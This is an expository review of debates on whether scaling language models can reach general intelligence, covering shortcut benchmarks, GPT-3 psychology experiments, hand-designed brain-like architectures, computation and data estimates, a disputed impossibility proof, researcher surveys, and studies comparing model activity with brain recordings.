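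The result looked too high, since the test requires knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied. Niven and Kao found that the word "not" often indicated the right answer. In 64% of the questions it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was the right one 61% of the time. Other common words gave similar hints. BERT could still reach 71% when given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim reversed, which made the other assumption correct. Each hint now pointed equally often to the right and wrong answers, and BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%.

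Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is fair for a model trained on 1,210 examples full of hints, but other training might have taught it more. In *ArgBench* (2026), Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues gave the original questions to newer models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.865 out of 1 with instructions alone and 0.908 with four examples. It had no training set to teach it which words gave the answer away, although the questions have been public since 2018 and may have been in its pretraining text.

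A similar shortcut appears in a newer test, but only in the older of two models. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) uses chains in which each argument attacks the one before it. A second argument defeats the first, but a third defeats the second and so reinstates the first. The first argument therefore survives only if the chain has an odd number of arguments. OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to accept the first argument regardless of the chain's length, and did badly on even-length chains of four or more arguments. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, made no mistakes.

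### Psychology experiments on GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested GPT-3 the way psychologists test people. They began with 12 well-known puzzles. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made typical human mistakes on the other six. Like most people, it answered that an outspoken woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

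Small changes to the puzzles gave much stranger results. One puzzle states that 15% of a city's taxis are blue and 85% are green. When asked how likely it was that a taxi in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In another, the task is to choose which of the cards A, K, 4 and 7 to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, A and 7, which most people miss, but it chose A and K when the cards came in a different order. Its training data probably included the original puzzles or discussions of them.

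Binz and Schulz therefore generated new problems by computer. GPT-3 chose between gambles fairly well, though not as well as people, while three smaller models in the same family did no better than chance. In a game of repeated choices between two options with uncertain payoffs, GPT-3 did better than people, scoring 2.72 points per choice less than it would have by always choosing the better option, while people scored 3.24 less. But unlike people, it did not deliberately try the less familiar option when it had more time left to use what it learned.

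GPT-3 did worst on cause and effect. Binz and Schulz described 20 wine casks that contained some of three substances, A, B and C. In one version, A produces both B and C, so adding B by hand has no effect on C. In the other, B produces A, which produces C, so adding B should make C more common. GPT-3 gave the same predictions in both versions, so they didn't depend on which substance caused which, although its answers about adding B happened to be right in the first version.

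Later models overcame many of these failures. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that ChatGPT mostly avoided the intuitive mistakes that earlier models made on such puzzles. A review, *Effective Generative AI* (2024), cites research in which methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat existing algorithms on several tests of causal reasoning. Exploration improved more slowly. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 explored better than models that answer without long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that such reasoning made models explore more like people in simple games, but the models adapted less well than people when the payoffs kept changing.

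### What people concluded at the time

In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that once researchers have a uniform design that works at any size, such as attention, they can keep enlarging it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. A model that predicts text can improve at first by learning spelling and grammar. After that, its remaining errors increasingly depend on facts and reasoning, so it has to learn these to improve further. Branwen attributed a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, that researchers still have to find the brain's modules one by one and need large computers mainly to help them search.

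Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reached the opposite conclusion in *MIT Technology Review* that August. In one of their tests, someone with a bad cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story by writing that the drinker was now dead. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned how words go together without learning about what they refer to, and called it "not a reliable interpreter of the world". Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 had been trained to continue stories, and the sniffing and hesitation read like the start of a murder story.

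The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. They define meaning as the link between words and what speakers intend to communicate about the world. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

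Yann LeCun, who had argued against innate machinery in the debate with Marcus, was also unimpressed. In October 2020, after the healthcare company Nabla found GPT-3 unfit for medical use, he compared scaling up language models to building aeroplanes that fly ever higher in the hope of reaching the moon. They may break altitude records, but the moon "will require a completely different approach". He still expected machines to learn their internal structure, but doubted that predicting text was the way to learn it.

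The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated scaling on Aaronson's blog in the summer of 2022. Pinker thought the concept of general intelligence was incoherent, because he saw intelligence as a set of different mechanisms for reaching different goals. He suspected that the models' silly blunders reflected a difference from human thought that scaling would not remove. Aaronson, who had just agreed to spend a year at OpenAI, replied that a machine able to do Einstein's work thousands of times faster would matter whatever people called it. He was also impressed by how often new models had passed limits that critics had set for earlier ones.

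### What follows from success

BERT and GPT-3 are good evidence that a model does not need a separate design for each language task. The shortcut tests weaken this evidence for particular tasks, because a high score on the argument test turned out not to measure an understanding of arguments. But later models strengthen the general conclusion. GPT-3 had scored close to chance on the inference test ANLI. Madaan and colleagues found that larger Llama and Mistral models, given only a few examples, far outperformed a BERT trained for the task, though none exceeded 70%. A model with a general design can still be better at some tasks than others. The Llama model that scored 0.908 at finding assumptions scored only 0.514 at best on a test of naming fallacies.

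Architecture still mattered. McCoy and colleagues trained four very different models on the same data, and all four relied on the shortcuts, though the one that received each sentence's grammatical tree as part of its input did best on the pairs that target runs of words. After training on the extra pairs, three of the models did well. The fourth ignored word order, so no number of examples could teach it to tell "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". Built-in structure therefore helped when the data gave little guidance, and mattered much less once the data improved, as long as the network could represent the relevant difference.

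BERT and GPT-3 are both learned, and they differ only in what people designed, such as the direction in which they read text. Comparing them therefore can't settle whether structure should be designed or learned. The alternative to both is a system like Soar, whose designers also decided how to divide the work among its parts.

The probes show that a network can organise itself, which is part of what supporters of learned structure claim, but not that the organisation resembles a brain's. BERT's stages match those of older software, and its trees match linguists' theories, which may or may not be right about how people process sentences. GPT-3's human-like mistakes are also weak evidence of a resemblance, since it learned from text written by people who make them. Testing for a resemblance requires comparing networks with measurements of brains, which researchers began to do on a larger scale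 in 2021.

Scaling GPT-3 up to general intelligence would work only if the loss kept falling, the falling loss brought the remaining abilities, and both happened before text or money ran out. GPT-3's results supported the first condition over the range that OpenAI tested, and the second for many tasks. Branwen and LeCun could both accept this evidence, because even if LeCun was right, scaled-up models would still have improved on most tests for some time, just as better aeroplanes fly higher. Only abilities that LeCun's view rules out could distinguish their predictions, and in 2020 GPT-3 had few such abilities.

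### What follows from failure

Arguments that GPT-3's failures showed a permanent limit have held up less well than arguments based on its successes. A model can fail because the prompt doesn't make clear what it should do. Branwen put this as a rule, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. The rule is sound, but it makes it hard to refute a claim that a model knows something, unless the people making the claim say in advance which prompts would be a fair test.

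A model may also need more training. Madaan and colleagues trained a network with 8 billion parameters on two trillion tokens, and it did no better than chance on HANS throughout. The fully trained Llama 3.1 of the same size did better, so they concluded that the ability appears late. Stopping at two trillion tokens could have suggested that a network of this size could never learn it. Reading only from left to right, which Brown and colleagues had partly blamed for GPT-3's ANLI scores, does not prevent better results, since the Llama and Mistral models that later did much better also read that way.

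Books and web pages are full of reports by people who changed something and observed the result, and a model can learn about interventions from those reports without doing the experiments. Binz and Schulz underestimated this when they judged such learning from passively received text to be hard or even impossible. Their recommendation that models should also act in the world and learn from the consequences is still reasonable, particularly because progress on exploration has been slower.

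Bender and Koller's argument rests on a definition of meaning rather than a list of errors. Its practical prediction has failed, since current chatbots give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. This doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because on their definition a useful answer doesn't prove understanding. For the same reason, the claim can't be used to predict what a language model will be unable to do. It also applies less directly to models trained on images as well as text, since Bender and Koller's conclusion was about systems that learn from words alone.

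Some failures do reflect a real limit. The model that ignored word order would have failed on swapped subjects and objects at any size. To show that a transformer has such a limit, critics need to identify information that its design discards or its training never supplies, and a list of mistakes doesn't do that. Even then, the fix doesn't have to be modules copied from the mind. McCoy and colleagues fixed most of BERT's errors on HANS by adding training pairs equal to about 8% of the original data, without changing the network.

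## Doubts that scaling is a practical path to general intelligence, from 2021

Some critics of scaling accept that a large enough network could learn whatever structure general intelligence needs, but they think training or automated search would need more computation, data or time than anyone can supply. They conclude that people should design the structure themselves or copy it from the brain.

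### Copying the brain's layout

Yamakawa made this argument in 2021 for the whole brain architecture approach, starting from the huge number of ways to combine computing mechanisms. If a system has 50 modules and its designers must decide for every pair whether information passes in each direction, they face 2,450 yes-or-no choices and about 10⁷³⁷ possible wiring plans, even before choosing what goes inside the modules. Brain anatomy could settle most of these choices.

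Few people know enough about both neuroscience and software to do this alone, so Yamakawa splits the job. Neuroscientists prepare a brain reference architecture, made up of two linked diagrams. The first shows which groups of neurons send signals to which others. The second is a hypothesis about what each group computes, in a format programmers already use for software components. Programmers can then work from the second diagram without reading the neuroscience.

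Yamakawa illustrates this with the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The neuroscientists first collect the anatomical data and decide on an overall function, in this case learning from rewards which actions to take. Next they list the ways the circuits could divide this function, given their known connections. Finally they reject any division that conflicts with findings about the brain, behaviour, evolution or development.

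The result in this case is actor-critic learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another predicts rewards. The error in the prediction is

δ = r + γV′ − V

where V is the total reward the system expected, r is the reward it has just received, V′ is what it expects from now on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If V is 5, r is 1, V′ is 6 and γ is 0.9, then δ is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. Things went better than expected, so the system becomes more likely to repeat the action. In Yamakawa's diagram, one population of neurons in the striatum calculates the value of actions and another in the substantia nigra calculates δ, which it sends out as a dopamine signal.

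A programmer first writes one component for each population, using simple fixed rules, then replaces the components one by one with networks that learn. Two projects that have modelled the same region for different tasks can later merge their versions, because both refer to the same place on the anatomical map.

The basal ganglia are a good example because there is direct evidence for the match. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one doesn't arrive, much as δ would rise and fall. But Sutton had published the learning rule in 1988, before researchers recognised it in the brain, so the example is weaker evidence that anatomy can lead programmers to a new algorithm.

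A huge design space also isn't necessarily hard to search. GPT-3's parameters have vastly more possible settings than 10⁷³⁷, but training found a useful one because it could calculate at every step which way to shift each parameter. A search among separate designs, which Yamakawa thought impractical, can't calculate a direction like this. However, a large plain network can imitate many modular designs by reducing the unwanted connections to almost nothing, so ordinary training already explores part of this space. Yamakawa's paper doesn't consider this possibility. It mentions language models only once, when it lists OpenAI among the groups pursuing AGI and calls OpenAI's recent results remarkable.

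### Goertzel's case for designing by hand

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, starts from what a machine could do with unlimited computing power. Such a machine would need only one procedure, building a model of the world that fits its observations and using it to work out which actions will achieve its goals. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, does this by considering every program that could have produced its observations, which no real computer could do.

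A practical system therefore needs faster versions of the procedure, each specialised for one kind of knowledge, such as facts, skills or sensations. They also need cognitive synergy, the mutual help that OpenCog relies on. Goertzel describes designing OpenCog as doing this specialisation "by hand", because no automatic method can yet handle anything so complex. A general AI could do it, but none exists yet, so human designers have to do the first round.

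Pretraining is a partial counterexample, since it turns a generic network into one with many specialised abilities, and Goertzel has conceded some of this. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had achieved "abstract reasoning or complex language processing" in a system whose abilities all emerge from simpler, non-symbolic processes. In 2023 he quoted the passage and withdrew the claim about language, because language models handle complex language quite well. He did not withdraw the claim about abstract reasoning, and he added that people had carefully engineered the transformer itself.

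The 2023 paper also suggests testing whether an AI system can build a particular app from a one-sentence request. The app helps advertisers find background music by combining a language model with a music search engine. Goertzel argues that most of the intelligence involved belongs to the app's designer, so a system that passed the test would be a step closer to human-level AI. He thought improved versions of existing models might pass, but was not sure. Coding agents built on language models now do this kind of job routinely, although they rely on a hand-written harness. Goertzel's broader claim, that language models are confined to the kinds of task already found on the internet, is hard to maintain now that AI systems prove theorems that no person had proved.

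### What evolution spent

The largest estimate of the computation needed to find intelligence by search is based on evolution. In a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past had performed. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at a typical time, most of them tiny and worm-like, and that each performed about 10⁴ operations a second. Over roughly a billion years, that gives a total of about 10⁴¹ operations.

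GPT-3's training took 3.15 × 10²³ operations, so evolution used about 300 quadrillion times as many. Training runs have grown since then. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but evolution's total is still about 200 trillion times that.

Cotra's report also contains a much smaller figure, for the computation a brain performs in the first 30 years of life. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to about 10²⁴, only three times the number used to train GPT-3. The objection that scaling is too expensive therefore depends on how much of evolution's computation a developer has to repeat. Scaling is hopeless for the foreseeable future if developers must repeat nearly all of it, but if they need very little, the largest companies passed the necessary amount years ago. Cotra gave the evolution figure only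 10% of the weight in the final forecast.

There are good reasons to think that 10⁴¹ is too high. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and most of the computation took place in animals that were never going to become intelligent. It also worked by blind trial and error, unlike training. But the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. It could also be too low because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012, any species that asks how hard intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, even if a billion similar planets produced only simple animals.

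Language models have another advantage over evolution, which is that they learn from text written by humans. GPT-3 learned a good deal of language with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used before the first human sentence. Because GPT-3 copied the results of that process, its success doesn't show that a search from scratch would take little computation. But developers don't need to search from scratch while they have the text.

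### Words heard and bytes seen

Children hear about two to seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is over 2,000 times as many. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard. Critics often take these ratios to show that language models learn in a fundamentally wasteful way.

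The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, tests how much of this text is necessary. Entrants train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version, and the organisers test them on grammar and language understanding. The winners in 2023 modified BERT's design and did better on the combined tests than models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 the best entry combined BERT's training task with GPT's. Models can therefore learn most of the grammar in such tests without large amounts of text. Large amounts matter more for knowledge of the world, because a model can't learn facts that its text doesn't contain.

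The same competition shows that computation can partly replace data. In 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher, often because they went over the same text many times. For 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text, partly because children don't hear all the language of their childhood repeated hundreds of times. Attempts to imitate children more closely have been less successful. In 2023 many entrants presented simple text before difficult text, which mostly didn't help. In 2024 nobody beat the organisers' own models in the section that combined text with images.

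For an engineer, the fact that language models need more words than children do is a problem only if the words run out. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3.1 had already been trained on the equivalent of 5% of it. This limit on pretraining with human text is a more practical objection than the comparison with children.

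Yann LeCun compares the same quantities in bytes and gets a different answer. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes. The text used to train a large language model is about 100 terabytes and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text is too poor a source for human-level intelligence and that machines should learn mainly from video and other sensory data. He has proposed a design for doing this.

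The result depends heavily on the assumed data rate of each optic nerve fibre. This version uses one byte a second for each of the roughly two million fibres in the two optic nerves. In an earlier version, from 2024, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second and a smaller body of text, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the model. Most of the bytes are also redundant, since one moment of vision is usually very similar to the next. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a system can only learn to predict what is partly predictable.

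People born blind are a better test, because they develop general intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. The ears have about 60,000 nerve fibres, and the skin has about 230,000 for touch. At one byte a second each, these would deliver about 17 terabytes by the age of four, or 15% of LeCun's figure for sight. Blind people also learn a lot about vision. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2019 that adults blind from birth distinguish "peek" from "stare" and "sparkle" from "glow" much as sighted people do, which they must have learned mostly from language.

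General intelligence therefore doesn't require as much data as LeCun calculates. Blind children don't refute his more basic claim, that a mind needs experience of the physical world, because they still handle objects, move around and find out what their actions do. But that claim is a reason to train on different data, not to design the parts of a mind by hand.

### An attempted proof that learning is too hard

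van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to replace such estimates with a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, A, below a certain length, that satisfies

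Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those a person might choose in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. If four out of 256 behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 1.6% of the time, and the program has to do better than this by a margin ε. The margin can be tiny, and it can even shrink as n grows, provided it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

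A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. Doubling n makes n³ eight times larger, but it squares 2ⁿ, so a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps soon defeats any computer. The argument that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable has five steps:

1. In a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given a standard but unproved assumption in computer science.
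2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method.
3. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". Since there are only two labels, guessing is right half the time.
4. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on new strings, and keep the best one. If a perfect short program exists, the method will almost certainly have found something clearly better than guessing. If none exists, it can't have.
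5. The best score therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no fast learning method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which seem human until someone tests them properly. They also say that modelling the mind piece by piece would not avoid the theorem, because if it worked, assembling the pieces would be a fast method of the kind the theorem rules out. If they are right, Yamakawa's project is as hopeless as scaling.

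Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, first shows that the proof must contain an error. The proof does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so if they were replaced with ImageNet photographs and their labels, the same reasoning would prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, even though AlexNet did so in 2012. It would also prove that no machine can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

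The mistake is in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on the strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern. Human behaviour is much more regular. For instance, nearly every move in a record of people playing chess obeys the rules. A method could learn from such records but fail on arbitrary strings, in which case the best score in step 4 would be uninformative.

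Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid this by requiring the method to work on every kind of data. The proof would then be valid, but it would show only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable in practice because its general class is hard, even though many individual puzzles have a structure that makes them easy.

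Guerzhoy also considers whether someone might repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, some of which, such as those used in encryption, produce output that is practically impossible to predict from examples. But people can't do much encryption in their heads. If they use pen and paper and the training data include their notes, predicting the output may become easy. If the data leave out the notes or the secret key, failing to predict the output has little to do with intelligence. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and allow for learners whose inductive bias happens to suit that behaviour, as convolution suits photographs.

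This reply refutes the claim that the theorem rules out human-level AI. Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is tractable. Results from language models are at least encouraging on that question. If the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next token, a random guess from GPT-3's vocabulary is right about once in 50,000 tries, while GPT-3 typically gave the actual next token a probability of about one in five. A defender of the theorem could answer that it concerns how the computation required grows as situations become more complex, which can't be determined from a single model.

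### What researchers expect

Most researchers who have answered surveys doubt that scaling is enough. In mid-2022 Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked 327 active researchers in language processing whether scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, although respondents had guessed on average that 47% would. About half thought some important problems would need strong inductive biases designed by experts.

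The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a larger survey as part of a report by 24 experienced researchers. Of those surveyed, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Over 60% also saw an important role for symbolic methods, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticised the vast investment in scaling, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*.

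The 76% figure is less informative than it looks. TechSpot describes the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, but "current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning, tools and new training methods. People who expected AGI to come from one more modest invention could have answered "unlikely". The 475 respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, and AAAI warns that the group answering on each topic was self-selected. Only 31%, for example, answered the questions on robots and other AI with bodies. Academics made up 67% of the respondents and people in companies only 19%, as van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, although companies train nearly all the largest models.

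Researchers can doubt scaling and still expect human-level AI fairly soon. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. These are opinions about a fast-moving field, and the AAAI survey closed before the models of late 2025 and 2026 appeared.

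### The cost of the designed route

People who think scaling is too expensive rarely estimate what it would cost to design brain-like structure instead. The first difficulty with designing it is that much of the necessary neuroscience is missing. When Yamakawa wrote in 2021, nobody had complete counts of the neurons in each region of the human brain, and the only map of chemical messengers across a whole brain came from flies. The reference architecture therefore relies mainly on human data for the neocortex and on monkey and rodent data for much of the rest. Scientists also understood the operating principles of only a few regions.

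Yamakawa's method fills these gaps with hypotheses, and the database can hold several that contradict each other. If 100 regions each had three plausible hypotheses, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to combine them. Anatomy would have ruled out most of the original possibilities, but programmers would still have to build and test systems to choose among the rest, which is the resource-intensive search the method was meant to avoid.

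Better wiring diagrams will help but are not enough. In 2024 scientists published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain is more than a million times that volume. Biologists have had nearly all the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet simulations of its 302 neurons have reproduced only some of its behaviour, such as crawling towards food.

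The work also takes a lot of skilled labour. For the prototype database, a neuroscientist read papers and typed the findings into a spreadsheet. Language models could now do much of this reading, so scaling may reduce the labour that the designed route needs. Yamakawa's plan has four milestones: the anatomy of nearly the whole brain, a diagram of its functions, software that covers all of it, and finally a search for general intelligence among designs close to the brain's. Yamakawa accepts that something may still be missing even when all the parts work together.

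The results so far are modest. The method's first diagram covered path integration (keeping track of one's position while moving) in one area near the hippocampus. Since 1997, Goertzel has led or co-designed a series of systems (Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog and now OpenCog Hyperon), which have had some narrow commercial uses and served as research prototypes. Small budgets partly explain this record, so it doesn't prove that the approach fails.

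The European Union's Human Brain Project set out to simulate a human brain and spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023. It produced brain atlases, including one that Yamakawa's group uses, and computing tools for neuroscientists, but no simulated human brain. By comparison, outsiders estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 cost around $5 million. The comparison is unfair to the project because most of its money paid for neuroscience that has other uses, and because the GPT-3 figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. But a designer who wants to follow the brain closely needs that neuroscience, so the cost of this approach has to include it.

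## Comparing language models with brain recordings, 2021 to 2026

If training alone made networks resemble brains, nobody would need to copy the brain's layout by hand. Since 2021, researchers have tested for this resemblance on a large scale by using language models' internal activity to predict brain recordings from people who read or hear the same text. The tests concern how models represent words and sentences. They provide much less evidence about whether a model divides its work among separate parts, which researchers study by other methods.

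### From a scanner to a score

Researchers usually use an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's internal activity. They record people's brain activity while those people read or listen to text. Functional MRI (fMRI), the most common method, tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Researchers then run the same text through a language model and save the numbers one of its layers produces for each sentence.

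The next step is to find weights that turn the network's numbers into the signal in one voxel. If yᵢ is the signal for sentence i and xᵢ is the network's list of numbers for it, ridge regression picks the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the regression could fit random noise, because the largest GPT-2 produces 1,600 numbers per token and an experiment may include only a few hundred sentences. The researchers repeat the regression for every voxel.

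Researchers typically fit the weights on 80% of the sentences and predict the signals for the other 20%. The recordings are noisy, so even an ideal model would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, for example by checking how well other people's recordings predict one person's. If a model's correlation is 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.40, its brain score is 0.24/0.40, or 0.60.

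Squaring a correlation gives the share of the signal's variation that a prediction explains. Here that share is about 6% out of a possible 16%, or 36% of what the model could explain. The 60% figure is therefore not the share of the brain's activity that the model accounts for.

### The first large comparisons

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings: ten people reading short passages in an fMRI scanner, five people with electrodes on their brains reading sentences one word at a time, and five people listening to stories in a scanner. The best model, the largest GPT-2, scored close to 100% of the ceiling on the first two sets and 32% on the stories. The ceiling for the passages was only 0.32, so a perfect score on them meant explaining roughly a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

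Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Scores on the GLUE language-understanding tests showed no such correlation. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

GPT-2 with random parameters, and no training except for the regression, still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, while an equally long list of random numbers for each word scored below 15%. Schrimpf and colleagues inferred that the transformer's design makes it somewhat brain-like before it learns anything. They compared the invention of such designs to evolution, which may give a child's cortex enough structure to learn language quickly. If they were right, the design produced part of the resemblance to the brain without anyone intending it.

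Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, controlled the differences between models better by training their own. They trained 36 small transformers on the same Wikipedia text, some to predict the next word, like GPT, and others to fill in hidden words, like BERT. They compared these models with recordings of 102 people who read separate Dutch sentences for an hour in an fMRI scanner and an hour with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing than fMRI.

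The middle layers of the language models matched the brain recordings best. In one typical model, their average correlation with fMRI was 0.048, against an estimated ceiling of 0.060. Untrained networks averaged 0.019. With MEG, the model reached 0.041, about twice the estimated ceiling of 0.020. A model can exceed this kind of ceiling because it is based on other people's recordings, which are noisy too.

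Accuracy at predicting words affected the brain score more than any other property that Caucheteux and King measured, including the amount of training. But the most accurate networks did not have the highest scores. GPT-type networks matched fMRI recordings best when they predicted 32% of words correctly, and less well when they reached 46%. This is why the paper's title says that brains and algorithms "partially" converge.

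### Sentence length, position and other simple explanations

Brain signals can be predictable for reasons that have little to do with understanding language. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, looking for the simplest features that could produce the same scores.

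Feghhi and colleagues found a flaw in earlier studies, which had shuffled the sentences before choosing which to hold out, so sentences from one passage ended up in both the training and the test data. Because fMRI signals change slowly, neighbouring sentences have similar recordings whatever their content. Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that encoded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it. These features contained no information about language, yet they predicted the recordings for the passages better than GPT-2 did, and they accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 predicted in one experiment and 63% in another.

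When Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, GPT-2 now explained only 3 to 4% of the variation in the recordings of people reading passages. The ranking of its layers also reversed, with the middle layers going from worst on shuffled data to best.

The number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98% of what untrained GPT-2 predicted in one experiment and 100% in the other. Even a random network carries both kinds of information. It adds a fixed list of numbers for each position in the text, so sentences in the same position get similar activity. The numbers in its later layers also tend to average slightly above zero, so their sum over a sentence is larger when the sentence is longer. The untrained scores on these recordings are therefore not evidence that the transformer's design is brain-like.

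For the trained network, Feghhi and colleagues added word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning the same way wherever it appears. Word vectors, length and position together accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT-2 predicted. Adding word senses (a computer mouse versus a rodent) and sentence structure raised these figures to 90% and 98%.

| Recordings | GPT-2's score in 2021 | Reanalysis in 2024 |
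|---|---|---|
| Reading passages, fMRI | About 100% of the ceiling | Length, position and word vectors account for 81–90% of the prediction |
| Reading sentences, electrodes | About 100% of the ceiling | Position of the word accounts for 82% of the prediction |
| Listening to stories, fMRI | 32% of the ceiling | No better than chance |

In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to more models and recordings. They found that the way researchers extract a network's activity can favour one class of models over another. Position and the rate at which words arrive predicted the recordings about as well as trained models did, and fully accounted for the scores of untrained ones.

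These criticisms apply to some studies much more than others. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed that shuffling had distorted well-known results, but said these came from "a particular thread of papers", and Hadidi and colleagues accept that many studies avoid the mistake. Feghhi and colleagues did not analyse recordings with many hours of data per person, where they thought context might matter much more. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* defends the basic finding with different checks. The correlations persisted when the researchers used new measures of similarity and when they compressed the models' activity into fewer numbers, and the correlations appeared only in models trained on human language.

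### Good predictions and shared mechanisms

A regression can predict brain activity from any features that vary with it. Sentence length can predict activity in the language areas, though nobody thinks the brain understands a sentence by counting its words. A language model might predict brain activity because the model and the brain both represent what words mean, even if they work out those meanings in completely different ways.

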